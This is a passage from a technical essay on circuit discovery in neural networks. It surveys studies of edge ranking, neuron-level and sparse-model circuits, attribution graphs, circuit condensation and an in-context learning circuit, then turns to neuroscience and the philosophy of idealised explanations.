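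The method of choosing edges also changed. In both papers, an edge's importance depends on its magnitude, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers it carries. The January method works backwards from the final prediction. It keeps every incoming edge whose magnitude exceeds a fixed threshold, moves to the nodes those edges come from and repeats. The May method divides each edge's magnitude by the total magnitude of the edges entering the same node, then runs a best-first search. At each step, the search adds the highest-scoring edge available and makes the edges that feed into it available. It stops when it has used up a fixed budget.

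The search probably matters less than the scores. If both methods used the same scores, they would build the same subgraphs, because best-first search adds every available edge above a threshold before any edge below it. When no edges above the threshold are left to add, it has exactly the edges that the January method would have kept. The budget mainly gives the researchers finer control over size, especially for very small subgraphs.

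Dividing by the total can change which edges are kept. Suppose two edges of magnitude 3 and 1 enter a node in an early layer, and three edges of magnitude 40, 5 and 5 enter a node in a late one. An absolute threshold of 4 keeps all three late edges and neither early one. The normalised scores are 0.75 and 0.25 for the early edges and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the late ones, so the largest edge at each node now ranks above all the others. Magnitudes often grow with depth in transformers, in which case an absolute threshold discards early edges that later computation depends on. In the model that Kervadec and colleagues show in detail, early and early-middle layers supply 80% of the edges in the 0.1% subgraph. This makes normalisation the most plausible explanation for the reversal, but the paper compares its score with several alternatives and not with the raw magnitudes of the January method.

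The January conclusion was therefore too strong. A poor ranking makes a network look dense because the researchers have to keep many useless edges to include the useful ones. If one method finds no small subgraph that works, another may still find one. The May figures have the same limitation, and the researchers describe them as an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful subgraph.

Both papers also rank edges without testing their effects. Two large vectors can cancel each other out, and a small one can carry the information that determines which of two names the model predicts. The researchers explain that intervening on millions of edges one by one would be impractical, and that ordinary text, unlike a sentence about Mary and John, has no obvious counterpart to swap in. Both papers then set the discarded edges to zero. Zero ablation can be disruptive even when it removes one head,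 and here it sometimes removes 99.9% of the graph or more. As a partial check in the May study, the researchers also tried a gentler ablation of attention edges, redistributing the lost weight among the remaining edges, and the results were consistent. They have not yet tried replacing edges with their averages.

### A small share of a very large graph

Even 0.1% of a network's edges can be too many for anyone to read. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 5,022,103 edges for a text of 100 tokens, so 0.1% is about 5,000 edges and 1% is about 50,000.

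Many of these edges probably have little to do with the particular text. In Qwen3-14B, the 20% of components that appear most often account for 80% of all the edges in the 0.1% subgraphs. The model presumably needs some of these components to process any text at all. Mean ablation leaves such components working, so a circuit for the Mary and John task does not have to include them. This is one reason why the counts of 26 attention heads and 5,000 edges measure different things and do not conflict.

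The number of edges needed also depends on the prediction. In the January study, OLMo2-7B needed nearly the whole graph to reproduce its prediction after a passage ending "dates back to the 17th century. Then", which could continue in many ways. In both studies, models tended to need more edges when they were uncertain and when the next word was rare. Texts that required many edges in one model also tended to require many in others, with an average correlation of about 0.5. These comparisons between texts are probably more reliable than the absolute percentages, because they held when the method changed.

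### Neurons as the parts

An edge that carries an MLP layer's entire output at one position is a large unit, and counting smaller units can give a very different result. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* examines how Llama 3.1 8B predicts a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". About 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness under mean ablation. The count does not include attention heads.

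The size of a circuit depends on which numbers one counts as neurons. An MLP layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, passes each resulting number separately through a non-linear function, and then mixes these numbers into the output that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with learned features counted the entries of that output as neurons. Counting the numbers before the mixing instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This is probably because the non-linear function acts on each of those numbers separately, which favours giving each one a separate role during training. Nothing similar favours the axes of the output, so a variable that occupies one direction there may involve most of them, like the sum s that the adder stored in two neurons.

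The number of neurons needed also depended on how they were ranked. With integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between two inputs, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of features from sparse autoencoders. Ranking the neurons with RelP removed this difference. RelP replaces the network's non-linear operations with linear approximations when it calculates each neuron's effect. It needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten. The final tests used the original network for both methods, so only the selection of neurons differed.

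Subject–verb agreement is a simple choice between two words. The evaluation used 40 held-out pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types. The paper also describes a harder case, in which the model has to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, and changing their activity changed the answer.

### Attribution graphs and error nodes

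A neuron may respond to many unrelated things, so a list of 200 neurons can be accurate and still hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced neurons with learned features that are easier to label. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Training penalises activity, so only a few features are active at a time. For an 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features had an average of 88 active per token.

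The researchers use these features to draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91. The graph correctly predicts which digit will change, but not always its new value.

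The features reproduce the MLP layers only approximately. The normalised reconstruction error was 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and errors in one layer affect the next. When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with the features, it chose the same next token as the original on about half of their test prompts. This test was harder than ordinary text would be, because they had chosen prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

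To study a particular prompt, they therefore add an error node wherever the features fall short:

error = real MLP output − output of the features

The features and the error together equal the real output by definition. The researchers also hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their original values. The corrected model therefore gives exactly the original predictions on that prompt. This is no evidence that the features are right, because any set of features would give the same match with a large enough error.

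An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can show that it raised the answer's score but not which earlier features or words produced it. If features account for 0.8 of an MLP layer's contribution to a margin and the error node for 0.2, we don't know what caused the 0.2. We also cannot predict the error on another prompt without running the original model on it. An error node could contain something as specific as the influence of "bone" on GPT-2's choice between "Sara" and "Courtney".

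Ameisen and colleagues measure how much each graph depends on error nodes. Their replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. It was 0.61 for one example graph, so about 39% of the influence came from error nodes. Their completeness score (another new use of that word) gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly features. It was 0.80 for the same graph.

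Removing the less influential nodes makes a graph readable but leaves more unexplained. For an acronym prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The researchers then group similar features by hand to make the simple diagrams they discuss. They deliberately don't measure whether these diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is about arithmetic.

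Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, the researchers also changed features in the original and compared the effects. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after a change, the responses of the substitute and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Because attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph also shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it, so it leaves out most of what the S-inhibition heads do in the Mary and John circuit.

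A neuron circuit needs no error nodes, because the neurons are the model's own parts. Researchers can therefore choose between neurons, which are exact but may be hard to interpret, and clearer parts that do not fully reproduce the model's activations.

### Training networks with few connections or few active neurons

Another option is to train a network whose own parts are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers that OpenAI trained on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Because each neuron has so few connections, the network is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

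They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks to a fixed standard, with everything else frozen at its average. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted code equally well. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the sign of the other depends on whether the mark is single or double.
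2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. In another task, the six channels that track how deeply lists are nested have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task beforehand. They also found that some concepts still shared nodes, though much less than in dense models.

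*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these transformers can be explained one at a time, a far higher proportion than in the dense models tested.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation, in training and in use, than dense models of similar ability. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a frontier model.

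Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activity instead of weights. Their five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only the eight most active at any position pass on their values. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. It kept 95% of that probability with only 11 neurons running and 20% with those 11 removed, so this circuit of 11 neurons is nearly sufficient but not quite complete. For 14 of 15 further predictions, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach the same 95% level, and the median circuit had 12.

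The design guarantees part of this result, because no more than 40 MLP neurons can be active at any position. Zero ablation is also less disruptive here than in an ordinary transformer, since nearly all the neurons are already at zero.

Limiting activity made predictions worse, but extra width compensated for it. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, approximately followed

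loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Reducing the number of neurons allowed to be active in each layer from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and using about 2.3 times as many neurons brings it back down. A dense model matched the main sparse model's loss with only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many as the sparse model had. These figures come from very small models trained on simple text, so the number of extra neurons needed to offset sparser activity may be different in larger models.

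### Concentrating one behaviour in an existing model

Both of these approaches require a new model. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts with an existing one and retrains it to perform a single behaviour through fewer edges. The original weights stay fixed, and training changes only a small set of added weights called an adapter. Each round has four steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate the importance of every remaining edge.
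2. Cut the weakest 30%, replacing what they carried with values from an altered prompt.
3. Train the adapter so that the reduced network matches the original model's output probabilities as closely as possible.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on unrelated text has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut. (Perplexity is another measure of how badly a model predicts text.)

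Senthil Kumar tried this on four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuit was smaller than the one the strongest standard search found in the unmodified model. On average, it had about an eighth as many edges. The same rounds without adapter training gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average, so the training accounts for most of the reduction.

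The table shows how the reduction varied and how accuracy changed when he removed the final circuit from the retrained model, compared with removing the same number of random edges. Chance accuracy on the name task is 50%.

| Behaviour | Average reduction in edges | Accuracy, intact | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 17.7× | 99% | 52% | 98% |
| Repeating a sequence | 18.2× | 100% | 0% | 96% |
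| Matching verb to subject | 5.1× | 74% | 22% | 62% |
| Naming a function's argument | 2.7× | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Condensation did not produce a small circuit for every behaviour. The final circuits had between 3 and 1,976 edges, and for argument names in one small Qwen model, condensation kept 1,877 edges, while the standard search needed 798. Retraining also raised perplexity by a median of 9% on Wikipedia text that played no part in the process, more than the 5% rise allowed in each round on that round's own test text.

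### What researchers can test in a small circuit

Proving that a circuit contains no smaller one that works requires testing every subset of its edges. A circuit with 13 edges has 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets, which a computer can test. The smallest comparable circuit in the unmodified models had 68 edges, and so about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets. Testing them all at a thousand a second would take more than nine billion years.

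Senthil Kumar tested every subset of 19 condensed circuits of at most 13 edges each. In 11 of them, no smaller subset kept accuracy within the 5-point tolerance. Seven others had one to three edges too many, and the remaining circuit had 12 edges when three would have been enough. This is a stronger check of minimality than Wang and colleagues could make for their 26 heads. However, its standard is accuracy rather than the margin, and a single part of network B would meet that standard.

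Testing every pair is feasible in somewhat larger circuits, since 13 edges form only 78 pairs. Senthil Kumar removed every pair of edges in 48 circuits. Each circuit, even those with three edges, contained at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two separate effects. In the larger condensed circuits, removing a single edge usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, so retraining had reduced the number of causes without making each one necessary.

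### Whether the new circuit explains the old model

Suppose we retrained network B until three of its parts contributed 1 each and the other 97 contributed nothing. The margin would still be 3, and a circuit of those three parts would explain all of it. But in the original network, the same three parts contributed only 0.09 in total. Retraining would have changed the causes while leaving the output the same, so matching outputs cannot show that the new circuit explains the old network.

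Senthil Kumar offers several kinds of evidence that condensation does not create a new mechanism. A standard search of the original model typically found a larger circuit that contained all the condensed circuit's edges, while a random set of edges the same size as the larger circuit contained 8% of them. For the name task in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit uses 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. It keeps all three name movers and drops three of the eight backups.

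The condensed circuits also chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts, and they predicted its mistakes better than equally small circuits from the unmodified model did. Given one prompt that the original model got wrong and one that it got right, they correctly ranked the first as riskier about 89% of the time, compared with 65% for the other circuits. But only 11 of the 32 combinations allowed this test, and the ten successes were all on verb agreement or repeated sequences. The adapter had also been trained to match the original model's output probabilities, so it could have learned the pattern of mistakes without reproducing their causes.

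An intervention on the name task suggests that retraining changed how the model reaches the answer. Senthil Kumar replaced the signal that the S-inhibition heads are supposed to carry, using the same edges each time, and checked whether the answer switched to the other name, as the three-step algorithm predicts. The answer switched in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the unmodified model. The algorithm therefore fits the condensed circuit better than it fits GPT-2, probably because the original model has other routes to the answer, which the intervention leaves intact and condensation removes. Senthil Kumar accepts that the circuit describes the retrained model and may not exactly match the original.

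Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP layer to copy a sparse one. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. Two networks can therefore compute nearly the same function, one with few active parts and the other with widely spread ones. This doesn't show that an ordinary model contains a hidden sparse network, because the researchers built the sparse one first.

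Better evidence comes from using a sparse circuit to predict something new about a dense model. Gao and colleagues did this with the circuit for nested lists. The circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken as a list gets longer. They predicted that the sparse model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The dense models might make it for another reason, but the researchers found it by studying the sparse circuit.

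The most direct link Gao and colleagues tried between sparse and dense models is a set of "bridges", maps that translate a sparse model's internal activity into a dense model's and back. They trained the bridges together with a new sparse model, and required mixed runs, in which some layers came from each model, to give nearly the same predictions as the dense model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and used a linear map to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, which used a signal for whether a line of code should end with a colon.

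In the dense model, the signal for quotation marks is a direction that may involve many neurons. So a bridge could give a small explanation in terms of variables even if no small set of the dense model's parts produces the behaviour. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They tested two hand-picked signals in one four-layer dense model.

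## Causes shared by a population of components: a case study of in-context learning

Retraining can concentrate a behaviour in fewer parts, but it changes the network. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) instead tried to explain ordinary language models in which many parts contribute to the behaviour. They describe the models' procedure in a few steps and assign several of those steps to large groups of attention heads in which no single head is necessary. Their paper is a preprint about one narrow task.

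In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In this case study, each example consists of a short sentence, an arrow and a label. Every complaint might be labelled "bar" and every compliment "foo". The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label. The labels are arbitrary, so the model cannot have memorised the answer.

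Gao and Gao studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters. Most of their prompts had two classes and up to 12 examples. They measured the margin between the two labels in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

### A lookup table in the prompt

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) had described three steps: the model encodes each text, merges each example into the token for its label, and retrieves the labels of similar examples. Gao and Gao also describe what information the label tokens hold, which attention heads read it, and under what conditions the model looks it up.

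The account depends on how attention works. An attention head produces a query at its current position and compares it with a key at each earlier position. The better the match, the larger that position's share of attention, and the shares add up to 1. The head then copies a value from each position in proportion to its share.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example's sentence to the label after it. The label token then holds the class as a key and the label itself as a value.
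2. At the final arrow, other heads encode the class of the new sentence.
3. If any label has occurred more than once, a signal called the gate opens the lookup.
4. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers match the class of the new sentence to the keys and copy the corresponding labels.
5. Later layers turn what the readers collected into scores, while about two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label.

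To separate keys from values, Gao and Gao altered a prompt and transferred either the keys or the values it produced into a run on the original. They first swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt. For the eight most selective readers in Qwen, transferring the values lowered the margin by 2.16 nats, while transferring the keys raised it by 0.56. They then kept the original labels and replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class. This time, transferring the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats and transferring the values raised it by 0.10. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length hardly affected the answer.

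The gate is needed because a reader must always attend to some token. When the readers have nothing to copy, they attend mostly to the first token of the prompt, called an "attention sink". In three readers, adding the gate signal to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score relative to that of the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats. Random signals of the same size changed this relative score by at most 0.2 nats.

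Gao and Gao also trained small transformers on an artificial version of the task. A gate appeared only when the training data made it useless to look up labels that had occurred just once. This suggests that ordinary models learn a gate because most text contains no examples worth looking up.

The brakes correct a bias that arises because the readers attend more to recent labels. Without the brakes, the model favours whichever label came last. Removing 24 brakes from Qwen also raised its average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, whereas removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22 nats.

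### Groups of heads with small individual effects

Several steps of this short algorithm have widely spread causes. No writer accounts for more than 5% of the writers' effect, and removing six of the writers that Gao and Gao identified had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. Removing any single reader in Qwen lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads had almost no effect.

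The clearest case is the brakes in Llama. Gao and Gao removed each of the 288 heads in the top 12 layers, one at a time. No removal changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by no more than 0.03. They then removed the 24 heads whose individual removal had raised the margin most, all together and on new prompts. The margin rose by 1.90 nats (95% interval 1.12 to 2.67), compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. The new prompts matter because, when 288 effects are this small, some heads will rank highly by chance. With six examples per prompt instead of 12, removing the brakes raised the margin by only 0.57 nats, and removing Llama's readers had no detectable effect.

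These groups do not behave exactly like network B, whose contributions add up. In two of Qwen's layers, the effects of removing each head outside the circuit on its own added up to a loss of only 0.01 nats on one set of labels, but removing those heads together caused a loss of 0.36 nats. Removing some of the heads helped when done alone but stopped helping once the others were gone. This suggests that some heads compensate for one another, as backups do.

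Other steps of the same algorithm are concentrated in fewer heads. Two heads in Qwen account for 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class, and 16 heads detect repeated labels.

### How many heads must write the answer

Gao and Gao explain the large groups by a limit on what one head can write. Suppose that a head gives a share m of its attention to labels whose values differ by Δv. It multiplies what it copies by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. If w is the direction that favours the correct label over the other one, and ρ is the final rescaling factor, the head's direct contribution to the margin is

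m × (w · WΔv) / ρ

A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the contribution is at most

m × ‖w‖ × ‖WΔv‖ / ρ

If no head can contribute more than β, a margin of M requires at least M/β heads. In Qwen, no head directly wrote more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads (1.3/0.2 = 6.5, rounded up). If the correct answer changes, a head can go from adding 0.2 nats to subtracting 0.2, a swing of 0.4, so a change of 1.3 nats requires at least four heads.

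The figure of 1.3 is the average change when the new sentence switches class. The average margin on the same prompts was only 0.68, and four heads would be enough for that. But in Qwen, 14 heads produced half of the change and 46 produced 80%.

The bound covers only what heads write directly to the output, so it explains why several heads have to write the answer but not why ninety have to read the labels. When the class changed, the layers that contain the readers wrote only 0.36 nats of the 1.33-nat change, and the last six layers wrote 1.12. A single reader could in principle have a large effect by sending a signal that later heads amplified. The two heads that encode the class of the new sentence work this way.

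Gao and Gao tested whether there are many readers only because each one's output is too weak. If so, amplifying a few readers should make up for the loss of the rest. They removed 17 of the 20 strongest readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats for rare-word labels such as "quil" and by 0.50 for symbol labels such as "foo". Multiplying the output of the other three by four reduced these losses only to 0.46 and 0.44, and multiplying it by eight made the losses worse. They conclude that the 17 readers carry information that the other three lack, and they leave open why training spread the work this way.

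The algorithm does not require a large group of heads, since one or two reader heads did the whole lookup in the small transformers trained from scratch.

### A formula for the readers' attention

One formula describes how much attention each reader gives to the matching labels:

share = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c)

Here N is the number of labels in the prompt, and n is the number that match. Each head has its own L, which is how much higher a matching label scores than a non-matching one, and its own c, which covers all other positions, including the sink.

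If e^L is 3 and c is 12, a reader with six matches among 12 labels gives the matches 18/(18 + 6 + 12), or half, of its attention. With nine matches among 18 labels, the formula predicts that they get 27/48, or about 56%.

With constants fitted on 12-example prompts, the formula reproduced the attention of 127 of 140 heads in Qwen to within 0.1. It also predicted attention on prompts with only one example per class, with a median error of 0.07. But it failed on 18-example prompts, where the median error was 0.15, above the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set. On those prompts it predicted too much attention for more than 90% of the heads.

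Each head gave a nearly fixed share of its attention to matching labels. One reader gave them 18% when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so adding labels split almost the same amount of attention among more of them. The formula follows from the arithmetic of attention if L and c stay constant, so its failure shows that they change with the length of the prompt. Gao and Gao cannot yet explain why the share is nearly fixed.

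### Running the model with only the named heads

To test the circuit as a whole, Gao and Gao kept the heads they had identified and resample-ablated the others. Qwen has 1,152 heads. The table gives the margin in nats.

| Heads kept | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 189 named heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| Random set of about 79 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
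| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |

Gao and Gao report that 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. The figures in the table give 59% and 49%. Under mean ablation, the heads kept 77% and 60%.

The larger set adds 110 heads, which Gao and Gao found by studying prompts whose labels were ordinary words such as "animal". They call this circuit complete within the layers that do the lookup, because removing the remaining heads there no longer lowers the margin. But the circuit's margin is more than twice the model's, so it doesn't match the model either. They attribute the excess to brakes among the heads they left out, and a faithful circuit would have to include those brakes. A set of between 79 and 189 heads might match the model's average margin, but possibly only because the effects of the missing readers and missing brakes cancelled out.

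The test is narrower than the table suggests. Gao and Gao replaced outputs only at the final arrow and kept the late MLP layers, so the label tokens still received all their usual information. The test therefore checks how the model reads the labels' keys and values, but not how it writes them.

The choice of replacement could determine whether the test distinguished good circuits from bad ones. When Gao and Gao used averages from ordinary text, the margin for rare-word labels fell to nearly the same value whether they kept an earlier set of 67 named heads (−0.79), a random set (−0.83) or no heads (−0.82). In an early version of the test, they also took replacements from the same examples with a different pair of labels. The 79-head circuit then scored 0.49 nats above the model on symbol labels, but it scored 0.28 nats below the model in the corrected test.

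### Directions in place of a minimal set

A list of individually necessary heads would omit nearly all the readers and brakes. Wang and colleagues' weaker test of minimality might have included them, but Gao and Gao did not run it. They describe each population by the direction it reads or writes in the residual stream. That direction can serve as a single variable, as in causal abstraction, and they test whether it matters more than random directions.

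For example, the two heads that encode the class of the new sentence write a signal for the readers. The directions that the readers use for matching account for 64% of this signal, compared with 4% for a random set of directions of the same dimension.

The class signal also has a direction. The models never learn some classes from examples, such as classes that depend on a word's third letter. When Gao and Gao added the class direction by hand on such prompts, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, while random directions had little effect. They had to supply the class themselves, so the experiment shows that the rest of the circuit can use the signal but not that the model can compute it.

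A third test measured how much of the gate's effect passes through the readers' queries. Gao and Gao removed the heads that detect repeated labels and added the gate signal to prompts without repeats. The margin was then 0.58 nats above its normal level. This increase fell to 0.43 nats when they deleted the gate direction from the queries of twenty readers, but stayed at 0.58 when they deleted a random direction instead. About a quarter of the gate's effect therefore passes through those queries, or a third when the signal is twice as strong. Gao and Gao have not identified the route for the rest.

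These tests show that a direction has a specific effect, but not how many heads are needed to produce it. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly at right angles to anything the readers use, with a typical cosine of about 0.015 in Qwen. A stronger test would compare the proposed direction with other signals the model uses.

### What recurs in the three models

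Gao and Gao count a step as replicated if the same intervention has an effect in the same direction, with an interval that excludes zero, and the control has no such effect. The size of the effect can differ by up to a factor of three.

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes in keys and labels in values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heads that encode the new sentence's class | Two carry 40% of the effect | Many | Many |
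| Effect of a change of class that twenty readers carry (rare-word labels) | 60% | 105% | 45% |
| Route from the readers to the output | Partly through later layers | Partly through later layers | No later relay found |

The gate is weaker in Llama, which still gives a label on 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen. Removing the heads that detect repeats moved the gate signal in the predicted direction in all three models, but changed the margin as predicted only in Qwen. The evidence that the three models share an algorithm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they share a circuit. Gao and Gao argue that some of the algorithm's features, such as the need for a sink, follow from how attention works. A claim of universality requires this kind of argument.

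Other forms of in-context learning may work differently. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that the connections needed to recover at least 90% of Gemma-2 2B's performance varied from task to task. In some tasks, the model also used information from earlier examples to interpret later ones. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* describes a circuit that applies abstract rules through different stages: abstraction, induction and retrieval.

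### A neuron predicted from three features

Neuroscientists have also reduced a system with thousands of small causes to a few variables. Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, studied neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. Each neuron receives signals through thousands of synapses, its connections from other neurons. Researchers cannot yet record all these signals in a living animal, so Bast and colleagues built detailed simulations and looked for a simple rule that predicted when a simulated neuron would fire:

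weighted input = Σ a(distance) × b(time)

probability of firing = f(weighted input − penalty)

The sum runs over the active synapses. The weight a depends on a synapse's distance from the cell body, and b depends on how long ago the synapse was active. Excitatory synapses add to the sum and inhibitory ones subtract from it. The penalty is larger if the neuron has just fired, and f turns the result into a probability. The three features are where the active synapses are, when they were active, and when the neuron last fired.

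The rule predicted whether one simulated neuron would fire in the 25 milliseconds after a whisker moved, and it was right 96.7% of the time. Its average accuracy across seven simulated neurons was 90.9%. A weighted count was enough to predict firing, much as the sum of contributions was enough for network B, even though no small set of synapses was responsible.

The rule can also predict the effect of changing the inputs. When Bast and colleagues removed the signals that whisker movements produced in one group of cells, the neuron responded to fewer whiskers. *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins* (Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues, 2026) reports that an experiment on rats had confirmed this effect.

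But the rule leaves out causes inside the neuron. NMDA receptors, for example, respond non-linearly to input. Reducing their conductance in the simulation made the neuron less likely to respond to each whisker, so they are difference-makers. The rule reflects them only in its fitted weights, because they make distant synapses count for more and lengthen the period over which inputs add up. The original weights therefore cannot predict what happens when the receptors are blocked, and Bast and colleagues fitted new weights after changing the receptors.

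Calcium spikes, a kind of electrical pulse in the neuron's branches, occurred in 18% of the trials checked for them. The rule was about equally accurate in trials with the spikes (86%) and without them (90%). The spikes may have little effect on whether the neuron fires, or the fitted weights may already include their effect, but we can't tell which from predictive accuracy alone.

The rule also applies only when researchers move single whiskers of anaesthetised rats. It cannot predict bursts of firing, which are more common in awake animals.

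Meulemeester and colleagues warn that different internal mechanisms can produce the same activity. Their group generated 4.2 million models of one type of neuron with different internal parameters, and all of them reproduced its characteristic electrical behaviour. They therefore combine simple rules with interventions on the detailed models.

A similar rule for Gao and Gao's task would be to choose the label that accompanied sentences of the same class. With six examples per class, Qwen gives that label about 96% of the time. But we couldn't predict from this rule that removing 24 heads would nearly triple the margin.

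## Whether circuits are sound idealisations: the positions

If a rule for predicting Qwen's labels leaves out the model's attention heads, whether that matters depends on what we want the rule for. Many disputes about circuits also depend on what we want the circuit for, while others are about how networks work.

### When a false explanation is acceptable

Explainable AI is the broad field of methods for explaining the decisions of machine-learning models. Critics object that its explanations must be false, because they replace a complicated model with a simple one. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) replies that Boyle's law is false too, so falsehood alone can't be the problem. But some false assumptions do harm. To save computation, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution limited the spread of deposits from roads to 5 km, while deposits from farms could travel much further. This attributed too much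 of the pollution to farms, and the limit had to be dropped.

Sullivan proposes four groups of questions for telling the two kinds of case apart:

- **Purpose:** What is the explanation for, and what do people need to know about the model for that purpose?
- **Practice:** What kind of idealisation are the researchers attempting, and what justifies it?
- **Ideals and rules:** What values govern that practice, and what test would show that an explanation meets them?
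- **Presentation:** Do the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and its limits?

She takes minimalist idealisation as a working assumption for the practice, so an explanation may distort only what makes no difference. She suggests rules for testing whether an explanation meets this condition. Let b be the original model, e the simple model that explains it, X all the input features, and I the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

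- *Map* requires b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- *Elimination* requires b(X − Y) = b(X) for every subset Y of I. In other words, removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features leaves the decision unchanged.
- *Prob* relaxes either rule, requiring only that it hold with a probability above some threshold.

A simple model can pass *map* by giving the same answers, even if it reaches them for different reasons. *Elimination* checks whether the explanation identifies the right features, and researchers can apply it to one decision at a time.

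Sullivan applies these rules to LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for scoring how much each input feature contributed to a decision. LIME does this by fitting a linear formula to the model's behaviour around one input. According to Sullivan, Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that such methods are minimalist idealisations, because they simplify, flag difference-makers and focus on the causal pattern behind a decision. LIME's linear formula can be false, for example, and still correctly identify high debt as the main reason a bank's model rejected a loan. Sullivan objects that Fleisher describes what these methods are meant to do without showing that they do it.

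Sullivan concludes that these methods probably distort difference-makers as well. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Researchers have also manipulated LIME and SHAP so that their explanations hid the feature that mattered most. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests *elimination* directly, so she infers from the manipulation that the methods fail that rule. The manipulation is fairly weak evidence, because a method that someone can fool on purpose may still work on most ordinary models.

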